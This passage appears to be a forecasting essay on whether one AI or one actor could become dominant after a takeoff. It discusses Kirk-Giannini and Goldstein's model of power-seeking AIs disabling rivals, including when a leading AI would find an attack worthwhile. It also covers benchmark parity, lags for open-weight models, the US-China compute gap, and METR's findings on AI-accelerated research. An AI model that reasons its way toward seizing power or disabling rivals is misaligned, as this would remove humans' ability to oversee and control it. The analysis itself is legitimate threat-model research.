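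Fast and slow takeoffs may also not cover every case. Christiano's figures seemed to leave 20 to 40 percent for futures with neither, including those where a singleton halts growth early. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 30 percent chance, a slow one 40 and neither 30, and that early singletons make up half of the last group. With the first pair of invented figures, fast takeoffs contribute 15 percentage points to the chance of dominance, slow ones 4 and early singletons 15, for a total of 34 percent. An estimate that considered only fast and slow takeoffs would miss almost half of that total.

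### Attack, defense and lag

A model in *The Polarity Problem* helps explain when speed should matter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the two philosophers who wrote the draft, imagine two AIs that both seek power. The first tries to disable the second permanently before the second can protect itself. The result depends on three lengths of time:

- **Attack time:** how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack once its takeoff is over.
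- **Defense time:** how long an AI needs to make itself safe once its takeoff is over.
- **Lag:** how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.

The model assumes that takeoff takes equally long for both AIs, so its length cancels out. There is one winner if the attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defense time.

For example, suppose the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defense takes 3. The leader can strike 6 days after its takeoff ends, but the follower is not safe until day 63, so the leader wins. If instead the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, while a defense still takes 3, the follower is safe on day 18, twelve days before the leader can strike, and both AIs survive.

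Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also let the three times vary around these averages, with standard deviations of one to three days. The chance of a single winner is then almost 100 percent in the first case. In the second it is about 0.3 percent, because the follower's average margin of 12 days is nearly three times the combined standard deviation of 4.4 days.

They make a provisional case that an attack will probably take less time than a defense, and less time than the lag. Either condition would be enough to produce a single winner. In one illustration, someone who expects a lag of months and attacks that take days puts the probability of a single winner at 92 percent or more. That number comes almost entirely from the assumed durations, so it isn't independent evidence that one AI will win.

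They expect quick attacks because, in computer security, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. This advantage may disappear if both sides put in enough effort. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side has the same probability of finding any given flaw. If that probability is 50 percent, the attacker will find about 25 flaws that the defender missed. If it is 99.9 percent, the expected number is 0.1. AIs that are extremely good at finding flaws could therefore make software much safer, but only if defenders have time to repair nearly everything.

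In the model, a takeoff of one week and a takeoff of ten years have the same result if the lag, the attack time and the defense time are the same. Whether an attack succeeds depends only on these three times, however much more capable the leader is. Bostrom thought the shape of the takeoff mattered, because a leader pulls further ahead if progress speeds up at the end. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein grant that the shape would matter if the chance of success depended on relative capability. That assumption seems more realistic, so Bostrom is probably right on this point.

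Speed could also matter by changing the three times. If everything in the second case happened ten times as fast, the lag would be 1.5 days, the attack time 3 days and the defense time 0.3 days, and both AIs would still survive. A faster takeoff helps the leader in this model only if attacks speed up more than followers do. That could easily happen if the attack is a piece of software and the defense requires governments to notice the danger and agree on a response. An attack that requires new factories is more likely to be the slow part.

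The leader also has to decide that an attack is worthwhile. If winning is worth 1 to it, a failed attack 0 and peaceful coexistence 0.6, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. More rivals make success less likely, because a single winner has to beat all of them. A leader with an independent 90 percent chance of beating each rival has an 81 percent chance of beating two and a 59 percent chance of beating five. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has another reason to defend itself first, since somebody else may already be preparing an attack.

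Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out of their model because they think the AIs would have secrets to protect and no reliable way to commit to a deal. Yudkowsky expected nearly the opposite. They also doubt that the model fits a conflict between AIs and people, which would be more like an ordinary war. The same doubt applies to states that use AI against each other, so the model is of little use for estimating the chance that one state becomes dominant.

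### An early takeoff need not be a fast one

Someone could expect superintelligence in 2028 after three years of steady progress, or in 2060 after a one-week takeoff. If a researcher finds Byrnes's brain-like algorithm in 2060, the takeoff could be especially fast because there will probably be far more computers to run it on than there are today.

An early takeoff favors today's leaders because their advantages take years to copy. In computer chips, for example, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to improve its products substantially by 2030. But they think it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia, the American leader, by then, because American export controls restrict what it most needs to grow. The United States would therefore probably have many more chips than China if takeoff came in 2028, but it is hard to predict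 who would have the most in 2050.

A long wait also gives governments time to learn how to check military AIs for hidden loyalties, and rival states time to work out how to verify an agreement. But they might also create a singleton, if a world authority turns out to be the best way to control superintelligence. A longer wait therefore makes dominance by one of today's leaders less likely, but its effect on the chance of a singleton of any kind is unclear.

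Timelines may have a fairly small effect on a forecast without a deadline. Suppose someone puts the probability of a singleton at 40 percent if superintelligence arrives by 2030 and 25 percent if it arrives later. Raising the chance of arrival by 2030 from 20 to 60 percent increases the overall probability of a singleton only from 28 to 34 percent. Anthis's two revisions, of five points each, were about this size.

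Timelines affect forecasts much more when the forecasts have a deadline. In 2023, for example, Hanson gave a low estimate of near-term danger that relied heavily on his long timeline.

### Three companies close together

In late 2026 no AI company has a large visible lead. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a score of 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 55. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53.

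These scores cover only models that the public can use, but a result from the same month suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are also close in their unreleased research models. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

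According to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026), OpenAI announced on 26 October that an internal AI system had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and it published a manuscript with a computer-checkable version of the proof. Anthropic published its own refutation the next day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the discovery to an internal research version of its model Claude. The paper's algorithm also counts all the solutions to a puzzle, which is harder than finding whether any exist. Samoilova's Russian article *OpenAI and Anthropic Models Simultaneously Refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two companies reached the result independently.

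The one-day gap between publications probably understates the real lead, because a company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish as soon as a competitor does. One company could have been weeks ahead. Still, both made the same major discovery at roughly the same time, and neither needed the other's proof.

This favors Hanson, Christiano and Shulman over Yudkowsky, who in 2008 expected one project to have a crucial insight that the others lacked. It is only moderate evidence, though, because both companies had similar models and were working on a famous problem that many people had already stated precisely. Finding a better way to train AI might depend on solving a problem that is much harder to recognize, and a company that found one would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

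Near-parity also makes a win by one company less likely in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, because the leader has to disable its closest rival, not just an average one. If the top companies are two weeks apart, the leader can win only if its attack is very quick or the defense is very slow. But the same evidence is compatible with a dominant *country*, because all three companies are American, and the gaps between them wouldn't matter to a government that took control of all three.

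### How far behind the followers are

Such a government would next ask how far behind its foreign rivals were. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download. For each one, the lag runs from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index to the day the open-weight model's parameters became public.

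| Open-weight model | Lag when its parameters became public |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so it is shortest at release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. But Moonshot had started selling access to the model 12 days before it published the parameters. Measured from then, the company was only 52 days behind the best publicly available proprietary model. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

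Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison on 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to general ability, because developers can prepare their models for public ones, deliberately or not.

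Short lags support the view that AI's gains will spread, and they count most against forecasts that depend on a lead of several years. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, but no estimate here shows a lead that long. He also thought a few months could plausibly be enough if AI improved very rapidly, and the measured lags are consistent with a lead of that length.

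The United States is trying to widen its lead over Chinese AI developers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November the American government and AI companies moved to close three routes by which Chinese developers had kept up: smuggling Nvidia chips, renting them in data centers outside China, and training on the outputs of American models. He thinks the American lead, which was three to six months, is growing to nine. This is one commentator's judgment, made in the same month as the measures, so it is too early to know whether they work. If they do, the lead will have grown because of a political decision rather than a breakthrough.

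### The computing gap with China

China is much further behind in computing power than in the quality of its models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then estimated how many chips Huawei had installed.

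Cottier and Bye's best estimate is that the chips operating at the Chinese site have the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. The 90 percent interval for the Chinese site runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

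One pair of data centers isn't enough to compare the two countries' computing power, and the gap in chip production is even wider than the gap between those data centers. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. That ratio somewhat overstates the difference between the countries, because Chinese companies have also used Nvidia's chips.

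So far, China's best models are only months behind the leading ones, even though China has much less computing power. Copying and clever engineering have made up for a large part of the shortage. This is evidence against the idea that the actor with the most chips will automatically get far ahead.

The shortage may matter more once AIs do most of the research. A developer with 14 times as much computing power could run 14 times as many copies of an equally good AI researcher, or give each copy far more experiments to run. The gap therefore supports forecasts that an American company, state or alliance will become dominant, and it makes Hanson's one percent for a tiny project look even more reasonable. It gives much less support to Byrnes's forecast, in which a new algorithm would need so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups could afford to run it.

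### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied its internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup was 1.3x or 3x. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings.

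AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before. METR's figure is narrower because it is based on tasks with clear measures of success, and METR was uncertain how closely performance on them reflects real-world ability.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. This can be roughly compared with Bostrom's crossover, the point at which an AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, the acceleration adds one year's worth of progress at the old rate. AI would supply 0.8 of that added year, or 40 percent of all the progress. The share would be about 18 percent for a 1.3-fold speed-up and 53 percent for a threefold one.

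Anthropic has therefore probably not reached the crossover, though METR's range allows for the possibility that it has. The calculation ignores the help AI gave before October 2025, and it is hard to divide the credit when people and AIs work together. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw early signs that this might change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

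These findings make a fast takeoff more likely than if AI had turned out to be of little use in research. They support the expectation of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kokotajlo that AI would speed up AI research, but Christiano and Shulman expected this too, with weaker systems speeding up progress before the strongest ones arrived. A twofold increase while millions of people already use such systems fits Christiano and Shulman's view better than it fits a foom.

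It is less clear that Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of only 1.4 times. If that were the competitors' true pace, Anthropic would gain 0.6 years of progress at the old rate on them every year, which they could make up in about five months at their new pace. The October scores show no such lead, perhaps because Anthropic started from behind or because its best models are private. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks, so part of the difference in speed-up may not be real.

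Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could "accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, Anthropic knows things about speeding up research that would help its rivals, and it is withholding them, as Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo expected a leader to do. But OpenAI and Google may have equally valuable secrets, in which case secrecy wouldn't favor any one of the three.

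### If the feedback gets stronger

The best open-weight developers are about as many days behind the leading companies as they were in 2024, but the gap in capability may have grown. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. If the leading companies now improve 1.4 to 2 times as fast, 64 days of progress now equals 90 to 128 days at the earlier pace.

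If this continued until research was ten times as fast as in 2024, a 64-day lag would equal about 21 months of progress at the old pace. That would be close to the lead of a couple of years that Aschenbrenner considered decisive. If the lag instead shrank to about six days, the follower would be no worse off than in 2024. Kokotajlo explains in his work on how leads compound why so much depends on the speed of imitation. Two releases are far too few to show a trend in that speed.

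Past imitation may also be a poor guide to how quickly rivals will catch up, because the leading companies have sold access to most of their strong models, which lets competitors study them and train on their outputs. If a company kept its best AI to itself, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, its rivals would have to catch up without being able to study it, unless they stole it.

No one has measured the other two quantities in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model either. A lag of 64 days is long enough to produce a single winner if an attack takes a month, but not if an attack takes a year and a defense takes a week. We can learn almost nothing from benchmark scores and chip counts about how long a superintelligence would need to disable a well-defended rival, or whether the people in charge of the superintelligence would try.
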